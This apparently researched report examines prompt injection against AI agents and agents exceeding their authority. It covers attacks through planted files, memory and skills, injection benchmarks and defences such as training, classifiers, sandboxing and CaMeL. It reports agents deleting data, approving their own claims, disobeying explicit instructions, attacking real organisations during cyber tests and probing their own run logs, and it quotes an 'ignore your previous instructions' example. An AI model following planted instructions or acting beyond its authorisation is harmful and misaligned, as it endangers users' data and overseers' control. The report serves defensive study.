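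Forever then ran its own tests, which were demonstrations rather than observed attacks. With the customer's file, Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts. It also changed its own settings so that every later session on the computer would run the attacker's command. Claude Code was harder to fool, and the researchers wrote a different file for it. That file led it to send the user's login token to their server in about half of attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). With the token, they could take over the account. The success rates come from Forever, which sells software that monitors agents, as does the estimate that half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder.

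The changed settings matter for unsupervised work because one bad file can affect unrelated tasks. An agent's memory can have the same effect. In a July 2026 preprint, the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab found that instructions planted in memory files could be used to attack later sessions as well as the current one. An employee who finds today's expense claim correct may have no reason to suspect that the agent will misuse the mailbox next week.

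Attackers are also using other kinds of files. ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* reports malicious "skills", which are folders of instructions that teach an agent a task and can include programs for the agent to run. Google Cloud describes a malicious project file for a coding tool. One of its analysts verified the file, and Google linked it to a known group of attackers. The code editor reads the file when the developer opens the project, so the attack doesn't depend on deceiving a model.

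There is less evidence of completed theft. According to the blog FixVibeCode, in April 2026 the security firm Field Effect caught a coding agent that had downloaded and run a credential-stealing program after a developer copied a project that looked legitimate. The credentials were reportedly stolen in under two minutes, too quickly for a review of the finished work to help. The account is second-hand and the victim is unnamed, so it is weaker evidence than the attack that Forever Security blocked.

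## How often do such attacks succeed, and what do the defences cost?

Known attacks now rarely succeed against the best-protected agents. In the latest public tests, they succeed in about 2% of scenarios when the attacker has 15 attempts. Attackers who adapt their attacks to the target succeed more often. The defences with the strongest guarantees also prevent agents from doing much of their work.

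### The latest figures

The easiest figures to compare come from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests in which people try to hijack agents, and builds benchmarks from the attacks. Each scenario has a harmful goal, such as stealing data or making an unauthorised payment. The score is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attacks achieves the goal, averaged over the scenarios. The version in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has 1,810 attacks on coding, tool-use and computer-use agents.

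In July 2026, Anthropic published results in its system card for Claude Opus 5, which Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes. Gray Swan released its own results in December, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports them.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic, July |
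| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Anthropic, July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic, July |
| GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | 8.5% | OpenAI, September |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI, September |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Gray Swan, December |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | Gray Swan, December |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | Gray Swan, December |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice with different rates, so the attacks or settings must have differed, and figures from different publishers are only roughly comparable. The July and September figures predate newer models from both companies. In December's results, Anthropic's models came close behind Google's. Nvidia's Nemotron is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it without a vendor's safeguards.

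Google has disclosed less than its rivals. In a comparison of safety documents from mid-2026, VentureBeat found no published injection test for the Gemini 3 models. That makes outside testing more important. Gray Swan isn't fully independent, because it also runs private evaluations for AI labs, but it says it pays for its public tests itself and keeps full editorial control (Gray Swan, 2026).

These averages combine coding with computer use, which can be much riskier. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, an attack failed all 200 times in a constrained coding environment. On a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attack succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

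Newer models resist these attacks better. Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios and recorded no successful attacks, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios were a fair sample of what attackers try, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

OpenAI's internal tests count individual attacks instead of scenarios. The attacks come from GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in its other models. Indirect attacks, which arrive in content the agent reads, succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% of the time against GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Sol, the cheaper option, may be less safe than Astra. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives a figure that implies a success rate of 2.87%.

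A low attack success rate on one set of attacks doesn't predict a low rate on another. In OpenAI's indirect prompt-injection tests, the rate was 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 3.32% for Terra and 3.77% for Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. On Gray Swan's benchmark the order was reversed, with Sol at 20.0%, Terra at 30.4% and Luna at 43.9%.

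### Why the number of attempts matters

If each attempt succeeds with probability s and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − s)^n.

If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 1% success rate per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. At Astra's rate of 0.21%, that chance would be 19%.

Several developers have published attack success rates for both single and repeated attempts, so the assumption that attempts are independent can be checked. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

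| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates the risk in every case, and by a wide margin when there are many attempts. This is probably because scenarios differ. An agent may resist every attack in one scenario and fail quickly in another, much as agents always finish some tasks and never finish others.

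This is only partly reassuring, because attackers can choose their scenario. An attacker who knows that an agent guards payments well but forwards documents carelessly will target the documents. Attackers can also buy the same product and practise on their own account until an attack works, so the victim may see only the version that works. Zou (2025) said in a December 2025 talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, that 15–50% of attacks also work on other models, so practising on a different product can help too.

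An attacker can also reach many people at once. If 10,000 agents read a page whose hidden instructions work 0.21% of the time, the attacker will hijack about 21 of them on average, even if the agents don't fail independently of each other. But the vendor may notice the campaign and block it. OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that it had built rapid response systems to do this for its Atlas browser.

### What human attackers achieve

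Competitions let people invent new attacks and see how the agent responds. Gray Swan designed one with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and several AI companies. In it, 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*).

Each model faced an average of about 21,000 attacks, so that result shows that none was immune, but not how often an ordinary attack would work. It is more relevant to unsupervised runs because participants had to make the agent both do something harmful and hide it from the user, so reviewing the agent's final message might not have revealed the attack. The paper, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models are among those tested in such contests.

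*RedTeamCUA* (2025) is an academic benchmark for computer-use agents. It combines a virtual desktop with copies of websites, so an instruction planted on a web page can lead the agent to damage local files. Tests could start with the agent already viewing the planted instruction, so that a weak agent wouldn't seem safe just because it failed to reach the instruction. Across 864 test cases, attacks succeeded 42.9% of the time against an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.6% of the time against OpenAI's Operator. Both agents are long out of date.

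Security vendors still find gaps in newer models. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, during long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that agents are vulnerable.

### Why a fixed set of attacks flatters a defence

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 hidden instructions that all begin "ignore your previous instructions". A filter that deletes this phrase would bring the benchmark's attack success rate down to zero, but an attacker who noticed the filter could still get through by writing "accounts has changed the procedure for this invoice".

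An adaptive attack is one revised in response to the particular defence it faces. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* re-tested published defences with adaptive attacks and bypassed them. As the title suggests, the attacker has an advantage because the defender must commit to a defence first, and the attacker can study it before choosing what to do.

Later work supports this. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH trained small models with a method called PIPETTE. Standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks. The researchers then chose 40 tasks that were known weak spots and let attackers rewrite their injections about 250 times. These attacks succeeded on up to 10% of the tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). Because the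 second test used deliberately hard tasks, comparing the two rates doesn't isolate the effect of letting attackers adapt.

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, had an attack success rate of 0.00% in a test that Anthropic commissioned, but that a researcher's targeted attack later succeeded roughly 60–80% of the time in a small sample.

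Vendors have started using adaptive attackers in their own tests. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models score too well for the tests to distinguish between them. But Gray Swan's benchmark replays attacks that people wrote earlier, so its 2% rates probably understate how often a determined attacker could succeed against a new model. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter warns that attackers now use long passages resembling code, which models mistake for genuine instructions.

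### Training the model to resist

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions planted in what it reads. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the company's approach. An automated attacker tries to hijack the agent and learns from its successes and failures. ITPro explains that OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that worked, concentrating on those it still fails to resist, and the cycle repeats.

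In one internal demonstration, the automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, it sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI then trained Atlas against attacks like this one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a stronger version of the attacker, which improves through self-play.

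This training makes attacks less likely to succeed, but OpenAI's own test probably overstates the improvement. In that test, GPT-Red's success rate fell about eighteenfold between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, which is about a 3.5-fold reduction per attempt if attempts are independent. OpenAI trained Astra against the same kind of automated attacker that it used in its own test, so Astra would be expected to do better there.

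Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily make it harder to hijack. PIPETTE compared two automated attack tools on the same small model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. A copy of the model was trained on each collection, then both copies were attacked with methods that neither had seen. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy in 11. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. PIPETTE suggests that the tools kept reusing a few tricks in different words, so the larger collection mostly contained duplicates.

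Training cannot guarantee that an agent will resist every attack, because nobody can list all the possible attacks. If developers do it well, though, the agent can remain almost as useful as before. PIPETTE rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Without attacks, one hardened model finished 64.95% of tasks, compared with 61.86% for the original. With standard training, an agent can learn to quit whenever something looks suspicious. An attacker could then stop it from processing a company's expense claims by adding odd sentences to invoices.

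### Detecting attacks with a classifier

A classifier can screen both the content an agent reads and the actions it takes, and block whatever looks malicious. A vendor can update the classifier without retraining the agent. But if the classifier is itself a language model, an attacker can try to fool it as well as the agent, and no classifier is guaranteed to stop every attack.

Some added safeguards can work much better than others. Anthropic reports a browser test in which an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment. Without added safeguards, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's older safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, while its improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. These are shares of individual attacks, so the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works could be much higher.

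In the test of Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, safeguards cut the success rate of attackers who had 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, a reduction of only about a quarter. The two tests used different interfaces and units, but they suggest that safeguards that stop most single attacks can be much less effective against a persistent attacker.

Blocking content also removes information that the agent needs. PromptGuard, a detection tool, discards any email or document that it flags. Under one type of attack in the PIPETTE study, it blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE did, but the agent finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks. False alarms also remove genuine content when there is no attack. If an agent reads 200 genuine emails a day and a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of them, the agent misses one a day on average.

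### Asking the user first

An approval prompt can stop an attack that has already fooled the model. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user who saw a resignation letter addressed to the chief executive would presumably have refused to send it.

A confirmation prompt triggered by the harness can appear even when a hijacked model might not ask for one. According to Blockchain News, OpenAI's Safe Url works at the harness level. When it detects that an agent is about to send conversation data to a third party, it shows the user exactly what the agent would send and blocks the transfer unless the user confirms.

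OpenAI has measured how much it helps to give a model a policy on when it must ask for approval. The tests used ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, so they don't directly measure resistance to injection. With the policy, the rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. Astra's rate of data leaks stayed about the same, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. A model that applies the policy itself still takes some harmful actions without asking.

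Approval takes the user's time and means the run is no longer unsupervised, and people who answer many prompts may stop reading them. Approval is therefore most useful for a few serious actions that a person can judge at a glance, such as sending a resignation letter. One wrong digit in a bank account number is much harder to spot.

### Giving the agent less access

A company can limit what a hijacked agent can do. It might give the agent its own account that can create draft claims but not submit them, or run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to other files or to most of the internet. These limits apply even if an attack fools the model completely, as long as the company configures them properly and the isolation has no flaws.

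Atlas has a "logged out mode", in which the agent browses without the user's account credentials, so it can compare hotel prices but can't find an invoice in the user's mailbox. Another setting, Watch Mode, helps the user supervise and control the agent on sensitive sites, but doesn't reduce the agent's access.

Meta turned this approach into a rule of thumb in October 2025. Its "Agents Rule of Two" recommends that an agent have no more than two of the three ingredients of data theft in any one session: untrustworthy input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, Meta recommends supervision, such as human approval.

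That rules out fully unsupervised expense filing from a mailbox, unless the company splits the job between two agents. One would read the invoices and write a draft but be unable to send anything, and the other would submit the draft without having access to the mailbox. But the draft contains text from the invoices, so the second agent still reads untrustworthy input unless the company restricts the draft to fixed fields such as a date and an amount.

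The rule also doesn't cover harms that need only two of the ingredients, such as the deletion of files.

### Fixing the plan before reading anything

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL, a 2025 design that splits planning and reading between two models. The planning model sees the user's request and writes a program that fixes the sequence of actions. The quarantined model reads untrusted content but can't change that sequence. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before each action.

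Suppose a user writes, "Send the Lisbon hotel invoice to our new bookkeeper. Priya emailed me the address." CaMeL might handle the request like this:

1. The planning model writes a program: find Priya's message, extract an email address, find the invoice, attach it and send one email. It hasn't read any messages yet.
2. The software finds Priya's message, and the quarantined model extracts the address. The quarantined model has no tools, so it can only return text.
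3. The software labels the address as coming from Priya's message and the attachment as coming from the hotel.
4. Before sending, the software checks its rules. One rule might allow attachments to go only to addresses that came from the user or from a colleague's verified account.

If the invoice contains hidden instructions to forward the whole mailbox, nothing happens, because the program has no step that forwards the mailbox and the quarantined model can't add one.

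If an attacker sends a message that appears to be from Priya and contains the attacker's address, the plan still sends one email, but to the wrong person. Only the rule about the address's origin can stop it, by blocking the email or asking the user. The protection therefore depends on how good the rules are, and somebody has to write them. If the hotel's invoice shows a false total, CaMeL passes it on, because it controls which actions the agent takes and where data goes but doesn't check whether the data is true.

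*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all injection attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark while task performance stays comparable. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest and suggests that it will probably shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

The design is impractical when the right action depends on what the agent reads. If the user writes "do whatever Priya asks in her email", the planning model can't write a useful program without knowing what she asks. The planning model could read the email, but that would give up the protection. The system could instead propose a plan after reading the email and have the user approve it, but then the run would no longer be unsupervised.

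Computer use has this problem at almost every step. Sending the email takes one command through an API, but on a screen the agent has to find the compose button, type the address and attach the file, and it may run into a login page or a pop-up on the way. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the planning model, which never sees the screen, write out the possible branches in advance. When the program runs, it checks the screen, for example for a login page, and follows the matching branch.

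These plans need about ten times as many actions and branches as AgentDojo plans. Roughly half of each plan is fallbacks that don't run on any given attempt. On OSWorld, the larger commercial models kept at most 57% of their normal performance. If that ratio applied to an agent that finishes 80% of short desktop tasks, the agent would finish about 46%. Some small open models improved by up to 19%, perhaps because having a plan helped them.

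The guarantee also has a limit. It stops an attacker from adding a new action, but not from changing what appears on the screen so that the program follows the wrong branch, which is called branch steering. For example, a plan might include "if a cookie notice appears, click Accept", and a malicious page could display a fake notice over a button that accepts something else. The design includes redundant checks to make this harder.

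### Can the remaining risk be acceptable?

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Experts quoted in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) say the risks are "a feature not a bug". Bruce Schneier, who writes Schneier on Security, says the attack is impossible to prevent in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

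The comparison with scams also supports using agents. People still shop online and banks still make transfers despite fraud, because they can keep the losses below the value of the business. Several imperfect layers of defence could limit losses from agents in the same way. If a model resists 98% of attacks and a classifier catches 80% of the rest, only 0.4% succeed. The real figure is probably higher, because wording that gets past the model may also get past the classifier.

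The number of attacks and the damage each one does also affect whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose an agent files 1,000 claims a year and saves $6 on each, and a successful attack costs $20,000. With five attacks a year and a 2% success rate, the expected loss is $2,000, well below the $6,000 saved. With fifty attacks, the expected loss is $20,000, and the company should stop using the agent. If the company restricts the agent's account so that a hijacker can cause only $500 of damage, the expected loss from fifty attacks falls to $500.

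The number of attacks won't stay constant. Criminals go where they can make money, so the few crude attempts seen on the web so far may be a poor guide to what will happen when millions of agents can make payments. An agent that is safe enough today could become too risky to use even if its software doesn't change.

Agents also lack some of the protections that make fraud manageable. A bank can often reverse a payment or compensate the customer, but nobody can undo the leak of a mailbox. One working attack can also hijack many agents at once, whereas a scammer usually has to deceive people one at a time.

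The argument for layered defences is therefore strongest when the agent has limited access and someone can reverse its mistakes. An agent that only drafts expense claims may already meet both conditions. For an agent that can freely use a mailbox and a bank account, a 2% success rate against known attacks is too high, and the rate against a determined attacker is probably higher.

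## Do agents keep to what they were authorised to do?

Agents sometimes do things their users never allowed, even when nobody is attacking them. In an October 2026 test that used situations likely to prompt this behaviour, it occurred in about one run in five. More capable agents should misunderstand their users less often, but they may be just as likely to take a forbidden shortcut.

### Three kinds of overreach

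Access is not the same as permission. An employee who lets an agent into a mailbox to find an invoice has given it the ability to delete every message, but not permission to delete any of them. The agent might exceed its authority in three ways:

- It misreads the instruction. The employee asks it to "clear the Lisbon receipts", meaning that it should submit them, and it deletes them.
- It takes a shortcut. The expense system won't accept the claim without a manager's approval, so the agent ticks the approval box itself.
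- It knowingly disobeys. The employee writes "don't contact the hotel", and the agent notes the instruction but emails the hotel anyway to get a missing invoice.

The remedy depends on the cause. A clearer request would have saved the receipts, but the instruction about the hotel was already clear. To prevent that email, the company needs an agent that obeys such instructions or one that can't send email.

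An agent can also overreach by looking at data. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people supervised an agent through a scripted day. The study distinguishes action overreach, such as calling the airport when the task didn't include a call, from data overreach, such as reading the user's bank activity to help budget a trip. Both might be useful, which is partly why an agent might do them.

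### Why a more capable agent might not overstep less

Misreadings should become rarer as models get better at understanding requests. Shortcuts are different, because a shortcut is often a good way to finish the task. Suppose an agent looks for one only when the permitted route fails. Three quantities then determine how often it oversteps:

- s is the chance that the permitted route works.
- d is the chance that the agent finds an unauthorised shortcut when the permitted route fails.
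- w is the chance that it takes a shortcut it has found.

The agent oversteps at a rate of

(1 − s) × d × w.

A more capable agent needs shortcuts less often but finds more of them, so it can end up taking them more often. For example, suppose an agent's chance of completing a task without a shortcut rises from 60% to 80%, its chance of finding a shortcut when it needs one rises from 20% to 60%, and its chance of taking a shortcut it has found stays at 50%. The share of tasks in which it takes a shortcut then rises from 4% to 6%. Making the agent less willing to take shortcuts always lowers this share, but willingness reflects the agent's inclinations rather than its skill. Training could even increase willingness if it rewards finished tasks without checking how the agent finished them. Knowing disobedience also depends on inclination, since an agent can understand an instruction perfectly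 and still ignore it.

*Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes PropensityBench, a test that comes close to measuring w alone. The permitted approach always fails, but a harmful tool that works is available. On average, models chose the harmful tool 18.6% of the time without pressure and 46.9% under pressure. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, chose it 79% of the time under pressure, compared with 75.2% for the much smaller Qwen 3 8B.

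The tool's name also made a large difference. OpenAI's o4-mini misused the harmful tool 15.8% of the time, but this rose to 59.3% when the tool had an innocent name, even though it still came with a description of the consequences. This suggests that the models were avoiding alarming words more than the harm itself. All these models are now old, and the tasks came from dangerous fields such as biosecurity and hacking, so the percentages can't be applied to office work. The results do show that more capable models aren't necessarily more restrained.

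### Deletions, messages and payments in everyday tasks

The best-known accidents in ordinary use involve deleted data. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two. In 2025 an agent from Replit, a service for building software, destroyed more than 1,200 records while deploying software. In 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor erased PocketOS's live database and a backup stored in the same place during a migration. Neither agent's job included destroying live data. But a misreading, a shortcut or disobedience could each lead to the same deletion, so the outcome alone doesn't identify the cause.

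*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 documented cases of overreach from social media, forums, news reports, legal documents and research. In one, the user wanted the agent to diagnose a programming error and allowed it to consult a forum, but not to post there. When the researchers recreated the situation, an agent published sensitive code in a forum reply from the user's account. It then gave the user the correct fix, so a test that scored only the answer would have counted the run as a success.

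Public cases like these show what can go wrong, but not how often, because people are more likely to write about a deleted database than about a routine task that went well. Simulated tasks give a better idea of frequency. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, a benchmark released in November 2026 that draws on more than 10 million anonymised interactions with agents. It tests personal tasks that involve email, calendars, receipts and chats.

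Agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of attempts, and in about 10% of the attempts that produced a broadly correct result. In one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40.3% of the time. In another, they failed to spot and conceal a confidential access token 18.6% of the time.

Those figures include both overreach and ordinary mistakes. A wrong payment recommendation is usually an ordinary mistake, and a person can still reject it, but an unsupervised agent with a payment card might pay the bill.

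### How often agents overstep on harmless requests

Qu and colleagues count an action as "overeager" if the request didn't authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changed something or read from a place the researchers had marked in advance as sensitive. In one of their scenarios, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the last looks old but holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four coding products they tested deleted the password file.

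The study covered 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Rates ranged from 5.4% to 27.7% for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and from 0.2% to 4.5% for OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. The rate for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the harness.

Stating the limits also made a large difference. In one set of scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the request stated what the user consented to, but overstepped in 17.1% of them when it didn't. Much of the overreach in this study therefore came from failing to infer a limit rather than ignoring a stated one. Users can prevent some of it by stating the limits, but they probably won't think to mention an old file they have forgotten.

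Zhang and colleagues looked beyond programming, turning their 44 cases into 286 tasks in ten areas, including office work, travel and finance. Each task has an instruction, a list of criteria for completing it, and a list of actions that would exceed the user's authority. They judged completion and overreach separately. The agent could always finish by permitted means, but nothing stopped it from using unauthorised ones.

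Four models ran every task in three harnesses at two levels of reasoning effort, and overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate was almost the same among completed runs, at 19.1%, and configurations that completed more tasks did not overstep less. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 each completed about 95% of the tasks. In the same harness at high reasoning effort, Sol overstepped in 10.5% of its runs and GLM in 26.6%.

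| Condition | Overstepped | Compared with | Overstepped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% | High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| Action causes direct harm | 17.9% | No direct harm | 20.8% |
| Malicious planted instruction | 17.6% | Ordinary pressure | 23.5% |
| Agent asked the user before finishing | 14.0% | Agent didn't ask | 21.6% |

Only the last two differences were statistically significant. "Ordinary pressure" includes vague requests, leftover instructions from an earlier job, and permitted routes that take more steps than a forbidden one. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure than when an attacker had planted instructions. Training agents to resist prompt injection therefore won't be enough to keep them within their authority.

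Harmless overreach could be a sign that an agent will also overreach when it does damage, since the agents in this test were not clearly more careful when the unauthorised action was harmful. Suppose a user asks which emails could be deleted, and the agent deletes some promotions without waiting for an answer. The user has lost nothing of value and may not mind, but the agent might do the same with emails that matter.

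Asking the user may help less than the table suggests. Agents that ask may be more cautious anyway, and the simulated user always answered immediately and refused anything out of scope. Claude Sonnet 5 asked in 45.6% of its runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8.3%. Frequent questions also have the same drawbacks as approval prompts.

The choice of harness mattered much less here than in Qu and colleagues' study. Average rates for the three harnesses ranged from 18.1% to 19.7%, and OpenHands, one of the three, did not stand out as it had in that study. The two studies set up their harnesses differently, which may explain why their results differ.

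The 19.2% comes from tasks that Zhang and colleagues built around known failures, and 118 of the 286 tasks contained malicious instructions, so it isn't an estimate for everyday office work. The agents also mostly used text-based tools instead of a screen. The test could have missed some unauthorised actions, because runs lasted about five minutes, which left little time for problems that build up over a long job, and the researchers counted only the actions they had listed in advance.

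In an evaluation published in June 2026, Singapore AISI (2026) and its Korean counterpart also recommend testing capability and safety separately. They point out that an agent can complete a task and still share unnecessary data with the wrong people. An agent that gets stuck before it can send anything may look safe only because it failed the task.

### Attacks on real organisations during cyber tests

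The most serious cases come from tests of how well agents can find and exploit security weaknesses. In several of these tests in 2026, agents went beyond the exercise and attacked real organisations.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI made its own disclosure five days later. METR (2026) investigated with Redwood, another AI safety group, and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored, so the attack was a very large-scale case of taking a shortcut.

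At least some agents knowingly disobeyed. METR describes agents that recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway. Agents also looked into tampering with the records of their own runs, which a company needs if it reviews unsupervised work after the fact. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's account, so the published version may be incomplete.

On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its models had compromised three organisations during tests run with a partner, Irregular. It found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In one incident, a malicious software package that the agent had published ran on fifteen real machines. Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* says that the earliest incidents dated from April and that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything. The newspaper also relays a September report that Google's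 Gemini had hacked three companies during a test.

Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed the targets were part of a simulation, but Anthropic's review found clear evidence in the environment that the internet was real. The model's actions were also consistent with knowing this. If its stated belief was genuine, the attack was closer to a misreading than to disobedience. But when the researchers edited the transcript to make it plainer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked. Anthropic called the actions misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models kept trying to solve the exercise they had been given.

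The UK AI Security Institute's tests are harder to interpret. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic went outside their task in 10 of 122 runs, causing 19 incidents. These included planting malicious code and entering a private network without permission. The institute had given the agents internet access and asked the vendors to switch off the filters that block cyber misuse. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, the institute wasn't monitoring the runs continuously and is now introducing constant monitoring.

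Techopedia reports that the institute hadn't told the models explicitly which behaviour on the internet was acceptable. In some of the 19 actions, the models may therefore have misjudged a limit that hadn't been stated. But an Anthropic agent reasoned at times that GitHub, a website where programmers share code, was real and that its actions could have real consequences. The institute says it is still unclear what the agent understood. Defense One (2026) reports that the tests were deliberately "permissive" and that limits on internet access would probably have prevented the incidents.

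### The Indian advisory

On 15 October 2026, CERT-In, the Indian government's cybersecurity agency, issued an advisory it rated "critical". Several AI companies had told it that agents under evaluation had gone beyond their assigned tasks and reached the live systems of Indian organisations. The agents had read business records, including personal data and confidential material. Mint's *CERT-In issues critical alert after autonomous AI agents access live systems* (2026) reports that none of the organisations detected the access themselves. They found out only after the AI companies reviewed their own records.

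CERT-In didn't name the companies, so its cases may overlap with those Anthropic and Google's testers had already found. ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns of AI Agents Accessing Indian Firms' Systems, Confidential Data* (2026) explains that the advisory also covers criminals who use AI agents to attack companies, which is a separate problem.

The agency advises AI developers to block all outgoing network connections that a test doesn't strictly need, and to enforce this through the network rather than through instructions to the model. That advice makes sense for all three kinds of overreach, because a blocked connection stops an agent whether it has misunderstood its instructions or is ignoring them. The agency also advises organisations that run their own agents to give them as little access as possible and to keep logs for at least 180 days.

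### What cyber tests can say about office work

These incidents show that agents can cross a limit they have recognised and harm real organisations, but not how often this happens in office work. The UK institute found out-of-scope actions in 8.2% of its runs, while Anthropic found a compromised organisation in about 0.002% of the runs it reviewed, or one in 47,000. The rates differ partly because they count different things, and probably also because the agents had different amounts of freedom.

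Also, nobody has asked an agent that files expenses to break into anything, and the vendor's filters are normally on. The agent therefore has fewer reasons to attack another company, but it may still have reasons to tick an approval box meant for a manager.

Agents also break rules in tests that resemble a workplace more closely. GDPx, the SemiAnalysis benchmark from November, places each agent in a simulated workplace, usually for up to eight hours. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that models broke at least one task rule in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials. Safety filters were active for some models and lowered their scores on cyber and alignment tasks, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. Missing safeguards are therefore a less likely explanation for the rule-breaking than for the incidents in the UK tests.

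But "at least one rule" is a strict standard. If each trial had ten rules and an agent broke each one independently 32% of the time, it would break at least one in about 98% of trials, which is the rate in GDPx. A trivial breach also counts the same as a serious one, so the rate is weak evidence of how much damage agents would do. It is still good evidence that writing rules into a long task doesn't ensure that agents follow them all.

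### Are newer models better?

Overreach can fall sharply from one model to the next. In OpenAI's unauthorised-transaction tests, described in the previous section, GPT-6 Astra overstepped less than a fifth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol when neither had an approval policy. Comparisons with Astra's successors will need care, because OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests on 22 September and published new results for Astra.

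Reuters, relaying The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

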